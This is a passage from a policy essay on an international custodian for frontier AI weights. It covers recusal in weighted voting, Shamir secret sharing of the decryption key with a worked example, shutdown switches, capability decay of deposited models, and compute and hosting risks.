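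Council members have rarely followed the rule. Security Council Report's *In Hindsight* (2014) counts six that ever complied. France and Britain abstained in 1946 over a dispute with Lebanon and Syria, and Britain abstained again in two disputes in 1947. Egypt abstained in 1950, and Argentina was the last to do so, in 1960. India and Pakistan were the most consistent. Each abstained on every relevant vote about their conflict while it sat on the Council in the early 1950s. But neither had a veto to lose, and each could expect the other to abstain too.

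Members have usually chosen not to ask the Council's president who counts as a party. They have argued over whether a state that gives one side substantial military and political support is a party. In 2014 Russia vetoed a draft resolution on Ukraine without any discussion of the abstention rule. Lawfare's *Must Russia Abstain on Security Council Votes Regarding the Ukraine Crisis?* calls abstention obligatory in theory but voluntary in practice. Kato (2025), in *Revitalizing the obligatory abstention rule in the UN Security Council*, argues for reviving the rule.

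A custodian could write a better rule, but it would have to calculate the threshold correctly. Suppose votes are weighted, motions need 85%, and one producer must stand aside. If a motion still needs 85 votes, the producer's absence blocks it, because only 80 votes are left. If the motion needs 85% of the remaining votes, 68 are enough, though the other producer could still block it alone.

Recusal matters most when the camps are evenly matched. Suppose the rival's camp wants to suspend the applicant and the patron's camp defends it, so the producers' chamber splits five to five and the motion fails. If only the patron has to stand aside, the suspension passes in that chamber, five to four. If only the accusing producer has to stand aside, it fails, four to five. If both do, it fails on a four-to-four tie. Whoever decides which producers are interested parties may therefore determine the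 outcome.

It would therefore be better if the members did not decide who must stand aside. The charter could name the states that must always do so, such as the accused and the accuser, and let a judge settle doubtful cases before the vote. Producers would probably accept this more readily for suspensions than for the release of their own models, in which nearly everyone could claim an interest.

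### Splitting the key

The designs so far all depend on staff to carry out the members' decision. Cryptography can make access to the weights depend more directly on that decision. The custodian encrypts the weights so that nobody can use them without a secret number, the key. It then divides the key among the members so that a set number of them must combine their parts to rebuild it. *How to Share a Secret* (Shamir, 1979) shows how to do this so that one part too few reveals nothing about the key.

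Suppose there are five holders and any three should be enough. Let the key be 7, although a real one would be a far longer number. The custodian picks two more numbers at random, say 3 and 2, and writes a formula:

q(x) = 7 + 3x + 2x²

Holder 1 gets the formula's value at x = 1, which is 12. Holders 2, 3, 4 and 5 get 21, 34, 51 and 72. The custodian then destroys the formula.

The formula describes a curve, and three points are enough to fix a curve of this kind. The key is its value at zero. Holders 1, 2 and 3 can find it by calculating

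3 × 12 − 3 × 21 + 34 = 7

Holders 2, 3 and 4 use different multipliers and get the same answer:

6 × 21 − 8 × 34 + 3 × 51 = 7

Two holders can't work out the key, because for every possible key, some curve passes through it and both of their points. Shamir's method uses remainders after division by a prime number, which makes every possible key equally likely to someone who has only two parts. Even if two parts are lost and a thief steals two of the other three, the thief learns nothing about the key, and the remaining holders can still recover it if the theft left them their own copies.

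The custodian builds in weighted votes by giving some holders more parts. In Shamir's example, a company's president has three parts, each vice-president two and each executive one, and signing a cheque takes three parts. The weighted custodian would create 100 parts, give each producer 20, each ally four and each beneficiary one, and require 51 or 85 of them.

For two chambers, the custodian first splits the key into two numbers that add up to it, by choosing a random number and subtracting it from the key. It then splits one number among the ten producers and allies so that any six can rebuild it, and the other among the 28 beneficiaries so that any 15 can. Neither chamber can unlock the weights without the other, even if its members are unanimous.

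A split key also determines what happens by default, which negotiators might overlook. The weights stay locked unless enough holders take part, so a holder who is ill, undecided or not answering has the same effect as one who refuses. To make continued access the default, the custodian would have to leave the model running and instead split a key that signs orders to stop it. Its computers would stop the model only on an order with a valid signature, so the applicant would keep its access if too few holders took part. Forethought's project combines a split key with shutdown switches for every founder, so if one founder could use a switch alone, it could end access for everybody.

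A high threshold can also lock the weights away permanently. If unlocking them takes 85 of 100 parts and a producer leaves with its 20, the others have only 80 and can never open the deposit again. Shamir notes that an organisation can issue new parts for the same key, after which the old parts no longer combine with the new ones. A custodian would have to do this before the producer left, while enough holders were still willing to help.

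Anyone who brings enough parts together can rebuild the key, whether or not a vote was held. In the five-holder example, a dishonest holder needs two accomplices. In the two-chamber custodian, six producers or allies and 15 beneficiaries could meet in secret, rebuild the key and give the weights to a state that the members had refused. That would be a large conspiracy, but most of the conspirators would belong to governments that already cooperate, and a few might have sold their parts.

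The weights are also exposed once someone has decrypted them. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes chips with built-in secret keys, so that only chosen chips can decrypt a model. This would make it easier to know where the model was running, but someone who took a chip apart might extract its key unless the manufacturer had hardened it considerably. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, suggests that similar hardware could one day support verifiable commitments about access.

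The same work on verification describes splitting the model. A monitored data centre would run a small but essential part, perhaps one layer, and computers elsewhere would run the rest. A custodian could keep that layer and let beneficiaries supply most of the computing power. It could then suspend a state without having to recover the state's copy, which would be incomplete.

Split keys restrain every member except the one that produced the model, which still has the original. The producer can keep running the model, sell access to a state that the members have suspended, or give a copy to an ally they have turned down. Split keys therefore do not give beneficiaries control over the technology.

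### After the vote

Even if the release passes and enough holders produce their parts, the applicant still needs a useful model, machines to run it on, and a host state that does not interfere with those machines.

New AI models quickly overtake older ones. The Epoch Capabilities Index combines many tests into one score, and Epoch AI estimated in 2026 that the best score had risen by 14 points a year since September 2024. Google's Gemini 3 Pro led the index in November 2025 with 153 points. In July 2026 Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot, scored 157. If Google had deposited Gemini 3 Pro with the custodian on the day it came out, then eight months later the custodian would have been guarding a model that scored lower than one available as a free download.

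In May 2026 Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models were on average four months, or 8 points, behind the best closed ones. When scores rise by 14 points a year, an 8-point gap takes about seven months to build up. A deposited model that nobody replaces would therefore lose its advantage over open-weight models in roughly four to seven months. If a producer deposited its best model once a year, the custodian's copy would be no better than an open-weight model for at least five months of that year. If the producer made a new deposit every three months, the copy would never be more than about 3.5 points behind the producer's best model.

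A group of members without enough votes to defeat a motion may still be able to block a release by delaying the motion for half a year, either by asking for another report or by staying away from a meeting. A deadline for the vote could therefore help the applicant more than a lower voting threshold.

Old weights may keep their value longer for some purposes. In October 2026 Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the lag in cyber capabilities at six to seven months. Woodward and Rogoyski's *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) reports a test by British and American government institutes in which models tried to exploit 41 flaws in a piece of browser software. The strongest closed models, with their safeguards switched off, achieved the most serious kind of break-in on about 20 of the flaws, while Kimi K3 achieved it on none. A state that wanted help defending its networks might still prefer an older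 closed model. Free models could also become scarcer. Woodward and Rogoyski note reports that the United States was considering limits on access to Chinese open-weight models.

A state that downloads a model for free still needs computers to run it. The chipmaker AMD (2026) reports that the file for Kimi K3 takes up about 1.56 terabytes and that it tested one running copy on eight of its top processors. One copy might be enough for a research institute, but a country's hospitals and ministries would need many running at once. Woodward and Rogoyski estimate that a state would have to spend tens of millions of dollars, or in some cases the low hundreds of millions, on its own computers to run models for government and critical services. They also cite an estimate that the United States and China control about 90% of the computing power used to develop and run frontier AI.

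A custodian could buy computers for its members, but its members would have to vote for the budget. With weighted votes and a simple majority, the two producers and three allies could approve the applicant's release and then refuse to pay for the computers needed to use it. Beneficiaries would do better if every release came with a guaranteed amount of computing time, and if the previous year's budget continued whenever members failed to agree on a new one. Even these measures would not be enough if demand for computing time grew quickly.

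Finally, the computers have to be in some country. Harack, Trager and colleagues, in *Verification for International AI Governance*, discuss a neutral data centre that rival states have all checked. They find that states can already verify agreements to pool resources for a common goal, but that fear of misuse limits agreements to hand resources over. This is a good argument for running the models in a shared place instead of sending out copies. Members can check the hardware to learn what the machines are doing today, but that does not stop the host's police from entering the building or its grid operator from cutting the power.

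Woodward and Rogoyski point out that in June 2026 firms using Anthropic's models through the big cloud platforms lost access along with everyone else, because the American order applied to the models' supplier. A custodian that owned its copies might avoid that problem, but its host could issue an order of its own. Forethought's shutdown switches are meant for a host that seizes the machines. They would keep the host from using the models but would not restore the applicant's access.

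For that, the custodian would need a second site with its own copy of the weights and enough spare machines to take over, in a country unlikely to act together with the first site's host. It would also need holders willing to unlock the copy there at short notice. Each extra site costs money and gives thieves another target, so the producers would have some reason to vote against building one.
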